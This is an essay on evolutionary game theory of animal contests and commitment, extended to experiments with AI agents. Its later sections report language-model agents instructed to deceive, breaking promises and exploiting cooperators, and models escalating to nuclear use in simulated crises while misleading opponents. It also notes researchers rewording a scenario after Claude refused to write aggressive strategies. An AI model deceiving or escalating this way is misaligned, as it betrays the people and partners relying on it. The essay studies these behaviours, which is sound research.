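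Joyce Poole's later fieldwork on African elephants in Amboseli, Kenya, supports part of this idea. Bulls in musth usually dominate bulls that are not in musth, even larger ones. But musth also worsens a bull's physical condition, and older, larger bulls can stay in it much longer than young ones. The fluid may therefore indicate strength as well as rage.

Musth is less clearly a commitment. Bulls in musth are searching for females, so they may fight harder because they have more to gain. In that case fighting could be a bull's best choice even after a rival stood his ground, and his threat would be a warning in Schelling's sense. To show that musth commits a bull to fight, we would need to find bulls that keep fighting when retreating would leave them with more offspring. That is hard to establish because a bull may have decades of breeding ahead of him.

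It is also unclear why bulls could not fake the sign. A gland could evolve to secrete fluid in a calm bull unless secretion and aggression share a cause that makes them hard for selection to separate. The surge of testosterone that accompanies both may be such a cause, but a shared hormone doesn't guarantee that the link will last.

### Announcing how long one will wait

Maynard Smith reached a different conclusion about visible commitment in 1974. He considered a war of attrition in which one animal accurately announces how long it will wait and cannot change its mind. He argued that it is not foolish to compete with this animal, even if it has committed itself to waiting longer than the prize is worth, because its opponent can ignore the announcement.

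Suppose V = 4 and an animal announces a limit of 5. Its opponents ignore this and draw their own limits from the stable distribution of waiting times. The announcer averages 0 against them, as it would with any other fixed limit. When two announcers meet, each spends 5 and wins half the time, for an average of 2 − 5 = −3. Announcing therefore brings no advantage while it is rare and a loss once announcers meet each other.

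Opponents can do even better by ignoring announced limits above V and outlasting those below V. Maynard Smith therefore concluded that selection would oppose even accurate signals of intent.

The two results differ because the flexible animals give way to a commitment, whereas Maynard Smith's animals act as if they had not noticed it. His opponents pay for this. Against an announcer committed to a limit m, an animal that ignores the announcement averages

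2V·exp(−m/V) − V

With V = 4 and m = 5 this is about −1.7, while an animal that left at once would get 0. Ignoring the announcement is stable only because announcers are so rare that the loss hardly ever occurs.

This protection can erode, much as untested retaliation can. If there are no announcers, animals that would heed an announcement do as well as those that would ignore it, so they can become more common by drift. An announcer gets 4 from each animal that heeds it and averages 0 against the rest, so even a few animals that heed announcements give announcers an advantage. As announcers spread, animals that ignore them do worst. The population ends up with 57% announcers and 43% animals that heed them, and both types average 0, the same as the population did before announcers appeared.

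Bluffing can make it worthwhile to ignore announcements again. Suppose some animals announce a limit of 5 but leave as soon as they see the opponent staying. An animal that ignores announcements wins 4 from each of these bluffers. These wins outweigh its losses against genuine announcers once more than about 30% of announcers are bluffers. Maynard Smith's conclusion is therefore more convincing for announcements that animals can fake, although his argument assumed that animals could not fake them.

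### Fighting in front of bystanders

Animals may not need a special sign of commitment if others can watch them fight. As Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* reported in 2001, Rufus Johnstone of the University of Cambridge added eavesdroppers to the hawk-dove game. An eavesdropper watches other animals' contests, then plays Dove against an opponent that won its last contest and Hawk against one that lost.

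With V = 4 and C = 10, the share of Hawks stays at 40%, but eavesdroppers replace most of the Doves. The population settles at about 46% eavesdroppers and 14% Doves. At any time, 74% of Hawks have won their last contest, compared with 9% of Doves, so a recent win is a useful sign that an animal will fight.

| | No eavesdroppers | With eavesdroppers |
|---|---|---|
| How often an animal escalates | 40% | 63% |
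| Contests in which both escalate | 16% | 33% |
| Average payoff | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Eavesdroppers avoid some fights. If animals escalated 63% of the time without knowing anything about their opponents, both would escalate in 40% of contests. But eavesdropping also increases aggression, because a bystander that sees an animal win may give way to it in the next contest, while one that sees it lose is more likely to attack. The increase in aggression outweighs the avoidance, so there are more fights overall.

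Baker and colleagues added relatedness to this model and found that eavesdropping generally increased both aggression and escalated fights. At low relatedness, fights were still rarer than expected from the level of aggression, because eavesdroppers avoided aggressive opponents. At intermediate relatedness, fights were more common than expected, because aggressive animals met each other more often. At high relatedness, Doves replaced the aggressive strategies and fighting stopped.

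Real animals do respond to an audience. *A community context for aggression?* cites studies in which fights between males escalated when a female was watching. But a female is a possible mate, not a future opponent, so these studies don't directly test Johnstone's explanation.

An animal that fights harder because others are watching may lose more in the present contest than the prize justifies and recover the loss in later contests. Such an animal isn't necessarily committed, but it can look committed to its opponent, and a calculation based only on the present prize will underestimate how hard it will fight.

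### Threats that animals want to carry out

Many threats in animal societies may require no commitment. Cant (2010), in *The role of threats in animal cooperation*, contrasts them with a kidnapper's threat to kill a hostage, which is believable only if the kidnapper has bound himself in advance. Cant thinks animals may find it difficult to bind themselves in this way, though he notes that theorists have suggested some cases where they might. He expects animals mostly to threaten what they would want to do anyway, such as evicting a group member, leaving the group or attacking.

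The best evidence comes from a coral-dwelling goby that lives in groups ordered by size. Only the largest fish breed, and each of the others stays somewhat smaller than the fish above it. When Marion Wong and colleagues paired these fish in the laboratory, the larger fish tolerated a much smaller one but drove out one that was closer to its own size than neighbors in the hierarchy normally are. Fish that close in size were a threat, because the biggest subordinates often evicted the larger fish instead. In another experiment, subordinates stopped eating as they approached the size at which eviction became likely.

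Observers rarely see gobies evict rivals in the wild, so the threat of eviction works almost without being carried out. Unlike retaliation against a Hawk, eviction doesn't become less common when opponents test the threat, because a goby that evicts a growing rival protects its own position, and selection therefore favors evicting.

Dominant female banded mongooses evict other females to limit how many breed, but the threat of eviction doesn't seem to stop subordinates from breeding. Evicted mongooses can often return after aborting their litters, whereas a goby cannot shrink again and is unlikely to find another group. Dominant mongooses also sometimes evict females that are not breeding, so restraint does not guarantee safety. Cant concludes that a threat is most effective when it would do serious harm, falls on the right individual, and is understood by both sides.

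In the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, the dominant female can mark a challenger with a chemical, and other workers then punish the marked ant by holding her down. The danger to a challenger comes from these workers, so the dominant female does not have to be a committed fighter.

An animal may also gain by not noticing threats. Cant suggests that dominant *Polistes* wasps, which rarely leave the nest, may not know how well a subordinate could do elsewhere, which would make them insensitive to threats based on those alternatives. This resembles Maynard Smith's animals that ignore announcements, except that a wasp without the information can't start to respond to such threats when that would be better.

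Evidence of effective threats is still scarce, partly because few researchers have designed experiments to look for them. Cant recommends provoking the threat by breaking the apparent rules, as Wong and colleagues did by pairing fish that were too similar in size.

### Selection between committed and calculating players

Economists have studied a more general version of the problem, in which selection acts on whether players calculate at all. In *Evolutionary Selection and Rational Behavior*, Banerjee and Weibull (1995) examined competition between calculating players, who choose the best reply to their opponent, and programmed players, who always take the same action. If opponents recognize each other, the ability to adjust can be a weakness, even though a calculating player can always choose the action that a programmed player would have chosen. A Hawk gets 4 from a calculating player because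 that player sees that giving way is better than fighting.

Earlier examples had suggested that if players could recognize an opponent's type, selection could lead away from Nash equilibrium or destabilize wasteful equilibria. Banerjee and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players*, found that these examples were not robust. In their general model, selection remained closely connected to Nash equilibrium, though in a more complicated way. Wasteful equilibria could be weakly stable and efficient ones unstable, so recognition doesn't necessarily help a population avoid costly conflict.

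Calculating players need not win even if they respond only to the population as a whole. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) gives an example in which players who choose the best reply to the previous period's population need not eliminate players who inherit a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy does worse than some alternative whatever the opponents do.

Commitment also does less damage if the prize can be divided. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) compared obstinate players, who make the same demand of everyone, with sophisticated players, who recognize and adapt to their opponent's strategy. When the size of the prize was certain, evolution favored obstinate players who insisted on at least half, and the outcome was an equal split.

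Suppose that two players can divide a prize of 4, and that both get nothing if their demands total more than 4. In a population where everyone insists on 2, each player gets 2. A greedy player who insists on 3 gets nothing there, although it would get 3 against a sophisticated player, who would accept the remaining 1. Players who insist on half are as inflexible as Hawks, but they can agree with each other, whereas two Hawks can't because each demands everything.

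Inflexible demands are riskier if the size of the prize varies unpredictably. When the prize shrinks to 3, two players who insist on 2 both get nothing, while a sophisticated player would settle for 1, so sophisticated players can survive. But in the 1995 version of the paper, Ellingsen writes that "flexibility attracts greediness." Greedy players do well against flexible opponents, and conflict returns when greedy players meet each other.

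### Why some obstinate bargainers persist

In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Abreu and Gul analyzed bargaining between players who, unlike Ellingsen's, cannot recognize obstinacy. Most are rational, but a few are completely inflexible in their demands. A rational player can imitate an inflexible one, hoping that the opponent will give in first.

The survey *Reputational Bargaining* describes the simplest version, which is a war of attrition. Two players must divide a prize, but their demands add up to more than the prize. Each has probability z of being obstinate, meaning that it will never concede. A rational player that concedes gets whatever its opponent's demand leaves over. Until one player concedes, delay makes the prize worth less to both.

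Suppose that the prize is worth 4, both players demand 3, and delay reduces the value of an agreement at a rate of 10% per day. A player can concede and get 1, or wait in the hope of getting 3. Waiting lowers the value of that 1 at a rate of 0.1 per day, but if the opponent concedes, the player gets 2 more than by conceding. Waiting and conceding are therefore equally good if the opponent concedes at a rate of 0.1/2 = 5% per day.

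Only rational players ever concede here, so concessions can't continue at a constant rate indefinitely, as they can in the ordinary war of attrition. As rational players drop out, a player who is still waiting becomes more likely to be obstinate. This probability reaches 100% after about 92 days if z is 1% at the start, and after about 46 days if z is 10%. At that point, any remaining rational player concedes, while two obstinate players never agree.

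A small difference in reputation can have a large effect. Suppose one side has a 10% chance of being obstinate and the other only 1%. The last rational players on each side must concede at the same time, since neither side has a reason to continue once it knows the other is obstinate. So the side with the weaker reputation must concede immediately 90% of the time. Rational players then get an average payoff of 2.8 on the stronger side and 1 on the weaker side. Nearly all the players who benefit from the stronger reputation are rational.

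When both sides have the same reputation, rational players get an average payoff of only 1 each, because waiting must give them the same payoff as conceding at once. Delay wastes about half of the prize.

Abreu and Gul's model assumes that some players are obstinate and that rational players can imitate them, but it does not explain why obstinate players exist. In *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, Abreu and Sethi (2003) explained their existence by assuming that rational players' greater sophistication reduces their payoffs. However small this reduction is, a stable population must contain some programmed players, whom economists call behavioral types.

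The example helps show how such a small cost can matter. An obstinate player does as well as a rational player who waits until the end, except when the opponent is also obstinate. Against an obstinate opponent, the rational player eventually accepts 1, while the obstinate player gets nothing. The opponent is obstinate with probability z, and by the time the rational player accepts, delay has reduced the value of the 1 to z², so obstinacy lowers a player's average payoff by only z³.

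If sophistication lowers a player's payoff by 0.001, the two types do equally well when z³ = 0.001, so 10% of players are obstinate. Obstinate players do better and spread when their share is below 10%, while rational players do better when it is above. Even if the reduction is only one millionth, the obstinate share settles at 1%. Rare obstinate players almost never meet each other, so any reduction, however small, keeps them in the population.

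As in the balance between visible Hawks and flexible animals, clashes between committed players limit how common they become. But obstinate players don't have to be recognizable, because rational players give way to anyone who might be obstinate. When rational players imitate obstinate ones, a demand becomes a weaker sign of obstinacy but remains profitable for the obstinate players.

The obstinate share can be much larger if conceding leaves a player with almost nothing. If both sides demand 3.9 out of 4 and sophistication still reduces a player's payoff by 0.001, about 89% of players are obstinate and about 95% of the prize is wasted. An earlier version of the paper, *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining* (Abreu and Sethi, 2001), found that stable outcomes could range from immediate agreement to the loss of the whole prize. The share of programmed players was greatest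 when either very little or almost all of the prize was wasted.

A cost of sophistication favors simple behavior, which may include giving way as well as aggression. In the example with demands of 3, a player who always accepts 1 would do at least as well as a rational player and would avoid that cost, so it could invade the mixture of rational and obstinate players. Abreu and Sethi found that stability restricts which types can coexist and in what proportions, so we can't work out the final population by considering one demand at a time.

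People behave somewhat as these models predict. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer ran laboratory experiments based on Abreu and Gul's model. When they introduced obstinate types into the bargaining, subjects imitated them, as the theory predicts. They also found signs of complementary types, who gave in to the aggressive types in their opening demands. The experiments are evidence of an incentive to imitate obstinacy, but they can't show that selection would maintain obstinate types, because the researchers supplied those types themselves.

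Abreu and Sethi's result also depends on the assumption that calculating takes more effort than following a fixed rule. This seems reasonable for a single kind of contest, but an animal or person that faces many kinds of decision would need many fixed rules, while one general ability to calculate might serve for all of them. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* examines this trade-off. In its model, when strategies committed to one action can compete, the rational strategies that earlier models identified are no longer the only stable ones. The earlier predictions can return once the model includes complexity across different decisions. Selection may therefore favor obstinacy in a player that repeatedly faces the same dispute, and calculation in one whose disputes vary.

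## Experiments with artificial agents in contests

Researchers can set the exact payoffs of a contest between artificial agents and repeat it thousands of times. How they interpret the results depends on where the agents' behavior comes from. In some experiments, agents learn as they play by trying actions and repeating those that earn the most reward. In others, each strategy stays fixed and successful strategies become more common, as in the models of animal contests. Researchers also test language models that have already been trained on human writing and human ratings. These models may escalate or hold back in contests where selection would favor the opposite.

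### Agents that learn from reward

*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) simulated the hawk-dove game with two learning rules. A plain learner shifts its probability of escalating in whichever direction would have raised its payoff against the opponent it just met. A learner using the other rule, LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), also predicts how the opponent will adjust and tries to influence that adjustment.

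A plain learner trained against itself settled on the usual hawk-dove mixture, escalating with probability V/C. A LOLA learner trained against itself came to escalate 70% of the time, which was above V/C and earned it less.

We can see why in the running example. At the 40% mixture, escalating slightly more brings a player no direct gain or loss. But it also gives the opponent a reason to escalate less, and the player gains 0.04 for each percentage point by which the opponent does so. A LOLA learner therefore escalates more, expecting the opponent to escalate less. When both players do this, neither backs down as the other expected. Earlier researchers had called this behavior "arrogance," and it resembles two drivers in Chicken who both commit to going straight.

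The effect disappeared in large populations. Bouteiller and colleagues let 200,000 agents meet in random pairs, with each agent learning a little from every meeting. Under either learning rule, most agents became nearly pure Hawks or nearly pure Doves, and the average behavior matched the hawk-dove mixture. When half the population used each rule, LOLA learners were no more likely than plain learners to become Hawks, probably because an agent that almost always does the same thing has little left to learn and so gives its opponent no learning to influence.

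Bouteiller and colleagues point out that random matching matters because agents in permanent pairs would split into one Hawk and one Dove. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) found such a split between two agents that had to avoid colliding. A learner that trains against itself can't split this way, because both sides always behave identically.

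Two agents had to cross a grid of 64 by 64 cells, on paths that met either head-on or at right angles. Each agent received a reward for reaching the far side, a small penalty for each moment it took, and a large penalty for a collision. In both layouts, one agent learned to go straight ahead, while the other learned to step aside or wait. The starting positions were symmetric, so chance determined which agent found the reward first, and that agent became the one that never gave way.

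Theory predicts this outcome when two separate populations play each other, although the payoffs here differ slightly from those in hawk-dove. Two Doves share the prize, whereas two agents that both take a detour lose time. The experiment doesn't show whether the straight-going agent was committed, because its partner always moved out of the way. Pairing the straight-going agents from two separate training runs would test this. Neither would have had a reason to learn to step aside, so they would probably collide, at least at first.

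### Selection among strategies that language models wrote

Most of the selection experiments with large language models (LLMs) use the prisoner's dilemma. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for matches of 1,000 rounds. In each round, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

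The researchers asked for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each, and repeated this with three styles of instruction. GPT-4o then turned each strategy into a computer program. Most cooperative and neutral programs played tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying their opponent's last move. Most aggressive programs began by defecting. Claude often refused to write aggressive strategies when the story was about scientists who could share or hide their findings, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

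Each population had 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. After every agent had played every other, the simulation copied one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaced a randomly chosen agent. This continued until all 12 had the same attitude. If payoffs made no difference, an attitude's probability of taking over would equal its starting share, so the aggressive attitude would take over 33% of the time if four of the 12 agents started with it.

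Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. He ran each simulation 500 times, compared with 100 in the original. The table gives the share of simulations that ended with an entirely aggressive population, averaged over models and styles of instruction. In the rows with mistakes, each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by its opposite.

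| Aggressive agents at the start | Mistakes | Expected by chance | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | No | 33% | 13% | 13% |
| 4 of 12 | Yes | 33% | 23% | 29% |
| 8 of 12 | No | 67% | 46% | 42% |
| 8 of 12 | Yes | 67% | 57% | 65% |

Aggressive agents did worse than chance on average in every condition, but mistakes removed much of their disadvantage. Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes can hide aggression. If players never make mistakes, a sudden defection must be an attempt to exploit the opponent, but otherwise it could be an accident, so the case for retaliating is less clear.

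The averages hide large differences between models. When aggressive agents started with a majority and no agent made mistakes, they took over in 12% of simulations with strategies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 65% with strategies from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each figure is for one style of instruction. Zúñiga Bolívar found that the company that made a model was the best predictor of the outcome, but he warns against treating it as the cause. Each model also wrote the code for its own strategies, and the two Google models differed considerably from each other.

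An aggressive population can also be stable. With GPT-4o's strategies under the simplest instructions, two aggressive agents average 1.81 per round, while a cooperative agent that meets an aggressive one gets 1.55, so a rare cooperator can't invade. A rare aggressive agent can't invade a cooperative population either, because it gets 2.09 while the cooperators get 3.00. In a very large population with only these two types, aggression would spread once about 78% of agents were aggressive. In a population of 12, chance can move the share of aggressive agents past such a threshold in either direction.

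However, strategies labeled "aggressive" can behave very differently. Under one style of instruction, the models criticized and rewrote their own strategies, which made the aggressive ones more successful, largely because they cooperated more. Two aggressive programs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.00 per round before this revision and 2.43 after it. The revised programs took over from a majority in 59% of simulations, up from 12%, but a population of them would lose far less to conflict.

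### Why hawk-dove could turn out differently

Cooperative programs do well in these experiments because they retaliate, and they lose little by retaliating in the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what a player earns in a single round against an opponent certain to be aggressive.

| | Fight back | Give way |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0 |
| Hawk-dove, V = 4 and C = 10 | −3 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a defector does better by defecting too, whether or not this changes the opponent's behavior. In hawk-dove, yielding is the best reply to an aggressor, so fighting back is worthwhile only if it brings later benefits.

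Repeated play can provide those benefits. Suppose an opponent attacks until it meets resistance and then shares. Fighting it once scores 3 less than yielding, but sharing then brings 2 per round instead of 0, which makes up the loss within two rounds. Against an opponent that never stops attacking, fighting back scores 3 less than yielding in every round. A program that would keep attacking for all 1,000 rounds could therefore do well against opponents that predict it won't stop. In the prisoner's dilemma it would gain nothing from this reputation, because its opponents would defect as well.

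Hawk-dove should also have different end points from the prisoner's dilemma. Selection can maintain a population of defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, but in hawk-dove, when C is greater than V, it can't maintain a population of Hawks or one that always yields to them. So we can't infer from the success of cooperative programs that selection would favor restraint in hawk-dove, or from a stable population of defectors that Hawks would take over completely. If V is greater than C, hawk-dove is itself a prisoner's dilemma and the results apply more directly.

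### Groups too large for retaliation

Tit for tat also requires a player to know who defected. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied many-player games in which each player sees only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

One study modeled 512 people who use AI assistants. Each user picks one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and tells it to act selfishly or for the collective good, and the model writes a strategy. From time to time, users compare results with a random peer and are more likely to copy the peer's choices if the peer did better. The study ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size.

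In the public goods game, a player can give up 1 unit, which the game doubles and divides equally among the whole group. In the collective risk game, everyone gains 2 if at least half the group gives up 1 unit each; otherwise nobody gains anything. In the common pool game, players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest, that recovers only if they leave enough of it. The table shows the final share of selfish users and the group's total payoff on a scale from 0% (worst possible) to 100% (best possible).

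| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Total payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 65% | 89% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 82% | 57% | 91% | 23% |
| Common pool | 44% | 91% | 81% | 15% |

In the public goods game, a contributor loses more in a larger group. It gets back 0.5 of each unit it gives up in a group of 4, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also think that group selection protects cooperation in small groups. If half of all users are cooperative, one in 16 groups of 4 will consist entirely of cooperative users, who then do very well and attract imitators. A group of 64 will almost never be entirely cooperative. Group selection also made the rabbit virus in Australia milder.

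The collective risk game is the closest of the three to hawk-dove, because giving way is sometimes the best reply. If a group is exactly one contributor short, a player that contributes gives up 1 and gains 2. This seems to have helped small groups, which got 57% instead of the 14% they would have got if nobody had contributed. But groups of 64 got 23%, about what they would get if nobody contributed. One player's contribution rarely decides the outcome in a large group, so each player has little reason to give way.

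These results seem to conflict with the success of cooperation in populations of 12. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the difference comes from population size or how selection works. The games also differ, and the players' inability to retaliate against a particular defector may matter more than population size or the selection method. Willis and colleagues present their results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast, since real users also stay with a product out of loyalty or because switching is inconvenient.

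### Programs that can read each other, and agents that can talk

A commitment influences an opponent only if the opponent knows about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) let each player's program read the other's code before playing. An opponent could then check what a program would do instead of trusting an announcement.

The researchers used the model Kimi K2 and gave its agents different goals. Some sought the highest payoff without deceiving anyone, some could deceive whenever it helped, and some just maximized their payoff. Each pair of agents played ten rounds, rewriting their programs between rounds, and the researchers repeated this ten times. They then put the average payoffs into the replicator dynamics, starting with equal shares of each type, so the population's evolution was calculated and no agents actually reproduced.

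In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive population were both stable. In the Coin Game, however, the plain payoff maximizers took over from every starting mixture. In this game, two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colors. A player gains 1 for collecting a coin of its own color but loses 2 whenever its opponent takes one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation survived in the prisoner's dilemma because tit for tat is effective and easy to program, whereas the Coin Game requires planning in space and time.

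The opponent's code was visible, but the agents' programs analyzed it much less after the first round, when the agents had results to learn from. Only the deceptive agents regularly wrote programs meant to mislead, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

The main advantage of a visible commitment to fight is that it can make an opponent yield. In hawk-dove, yielding is the best reply to a program that plainly always escalates. The prisoner's dilemma can't show this advantage because the best reply to a program that plainly always defects is to defect, so its author gains nothing by making it readable. Running the same experiment with hawk-dove payoffs would test whether language models write programs that plainly always escalate, and whether other programs yield to them.

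In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave agents a much weaker way to reveal their intentions. Their agents, all based on Google's small Gemma 3 model, could send each other non-binding one-sentence messages. The researchers told some agents to be benevolent, some to deceive for their own benefit, and some ("neutral" agents) only to maximize their payoff. Each combination played 15 games of 30 rounds with messages and 15 without, and 10% of actions went wrong.

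In the prisoner's dilemma, messages helped honest agents recover from mistakes. After both players had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. Benevolent agents never broke a promise to cooperate, neutral agents broke about 1% of theirs, and deceptive agents broke 84%. Opponents soon stopped cooperating with the deceptive agents.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used the replicator dynamics, resampling their games 2,000 times to allow for chance. With messages, a benevolent population was stable in 70% of the resamples, and deceivers died out. Without messages, a neutral population was stable in 86% and a deceptive one in 26%. A benevolent agent earned 2.34 per round against a neutral agent, barely more than the 2.33 that a neutral agent earned against another neutral agent. Two benevolent agents earned only 1.90 each, so selection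 here would lower the population's average payoff.

Messages had the opposite effect in a four-player game. In each round, an agent could harvest apples or clean up waste that would eventually stop the apples from growing. Agents earned nothing for cleaning, but two cleaners per round were enough to keep the waste from building up. The table gives the average payoff per round when one deceptive agent joined three benevolent ones.

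| | Deceptive agent | Each benevolent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| With messages | 7.13 | 1.38 |

The deceiver often promised to clean and then harvested. In groups with a deceiver, the other agents cleaned about 63% of the time without messages and 71 to 78% of the time with them. With messages, the three others provided an average of 2.1 to 2.3 cleaners per round, just enough to keep the apples growing, and the deceiver took most of the harvest.

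This game is closer to hawk-dove than the prisoner's dilemma is. The others could not exclude the deceiver, and if they had stopped cleaning to punish it, they would have lost their own apples. The deceiver did not need to threaten anyone, because the others were better off doing its share of the work than letting the apple supply collapse. With messaging, groups that mixed benevolent and neutral agents earned a little over 2 per member, so a rare deceiver earning 7.13 should spread among them. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not run the replicator dynamics for this game, and all their agents used the same small model with instructions to be honest or deceptive. The experiment shows the effects of such instructions, but not whether selection would produce deceivers from agents that started without them.

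### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports contests in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional superpowers with nuclear weapons. The models had not been selected or trained for these contests. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

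On every turn, both sides announced an action and secretly chose one, which could differ from the one they announced. They picked from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne adapted from the 44 steps that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described in 1965. The options ran from complete surrender through conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but gave the models only descriptions in words. There was also a small chance each turn that the simulation would replace a side's choice with a more violent one. The other side saw the action but was not told it was an accident.

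At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike, and three games reached all-out nuclear war. Models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but none chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, even when losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

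Whether restraint succeeded depended on whether the game had a deadline. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost every game against another model. It behaved much like a recognizable Dove. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use on turn 4 and was over by turn 7, although both sides found each other's statements highly credible. These self-play games also fit the hawk-dove pattern, in which two restrained players do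 well and two that escalate do badly, but with one game per model this is only suggestive.

With a deadline, the highest level GPT-5.2 reached in a typical game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (between a threat of strategic attack and a final warning). This fits the theory of fatal fighting, since a side that will certainly lose on the last turn has no future to protect. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the rise.

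Two of the three all-out wars illustrate brinkmanship in Schelling's sense, in which a player deliberately raises the risk of a disaster it does not fully control. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and both times a simulated accident escalated its choice to all-out war. It had described the expanded campaign as "strictly limited" to military targets. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

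The models also misled each other. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At middle levels, its actions went further than its announcements 70% of the time, which is the reverse of bluffing. Claude also threatened strategic nuclear attack in 64% of its games but never launched one, and we can't know from these games whether it would have.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint by attacking suddenly near a deadline, when opponents did not expect it. The reputation does seem to have misled opponents. Just before one of these attacks, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of failing to follow through and predicted a conventional move. It is less clear that GPT-5.2 planned this. On the turn when it chose the expanded nuclear campaign, its announcement matched its choice, and the approaching deadline is enough to explain the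 timing of the attack.

Payne's scoring affects how we judge restraint. Every game had a winner, so two restrained players could not share the prize as two Doves do, and a nuclear strike could win a game outright. The win rates measure who gained the prize, V, but leave out most of the cost of fighting, C. If a nuclear exchange had counted as a disaster for both sides, Claude's record would look less successful and GPT-5.2's restraint would seem less foolish.

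A more general objection is that the scenarios were extreme and pushed the models toward conflict. In the instructions, Payne described one leader as unpredictable and, in one scenario, told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Some of what looks like a model's character may therefore be a role it was playing. Gemini, for example, wrote of using its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, but Claude wrote something similar when it played the unpredictable leader. Different models behaved very differently in the same scenario, however, so the instructions don't explain everything.

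The simulated nuclear strikes also harmed nobody, and the language models may have treated the exercise as a strategy game in which the aim is to win. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios are artificial and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. However, he cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

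The number of games was also small. An evenly matched player would win at least six of eight games about 14% of the time, so GPT-5.2's success under deadlines could be luck. Claude's six wins out of six are harder to attribute to luck, since an evenly matched player would do this only about once in 64 tries. The frequency of nuclear use is firmer evidence than either record, because it occurred in nearly every game and with all three models.

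## Conditions for brinkmanship or restraint among AI agents

The language models in Payne's simulated crises escalated readily, although they had not been selected for winning such contests. Selection could make escalation more or less common among AI agents. In evolutionary models of animal contests, an injury matters to the extent that it reduces the animal's number of offspring. AI agents have no offspring in the ordinary sense, so before we can apply these models to them, we need to know what multiplies when an agent succeeds, and who or what makes it multiply.

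### What selection acts on

At least three things can spread, and each is selected by something different. The same defeat can therefore be harmful at one level but not at another.

| What spreads | Who or what selects it | When a defeat adds to C |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior stored in a model's weights | The reward in training | The defeat lowers the reward |
| Prompts and configurations | Users and developers who copy what worked | They notice the loss and blame the setup |
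| Models sold as products | Buyers, developers and regulators | Sales fall, or the developer withdraws the model |

However much damage an agent does to its own user's business, C is zero if the damage doesn't change which agents people train, copy or buy. Selection also depends on what the people choosing agents can see. In the simulated market of Willis and colleagues, users can tell each other which model and attitude they chose and how satisfied they are. They can't share which strategy their assistant follows, because they usually don't know it, so selection acts on strategies only indirectly.

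Selection in training is the easiest to describe exactly. Reinforcement learning (RL) has a model produce many answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the result follows an equation from evolutionary biology that George Price, Maynard Smith's coauthor, published in 1970. Let s be how strongly an answer shows some trait, and ω the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

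ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

The first term measures selection. The second measures changes in the score of the same answer, and is zero for any trait we can read from the answer itself. Suppose that 40% of an agent's answers escalate, and a training step makes each of those answers 10% more likely. The covariance is 0.04, so the share of answers that escalate rises to 44%.

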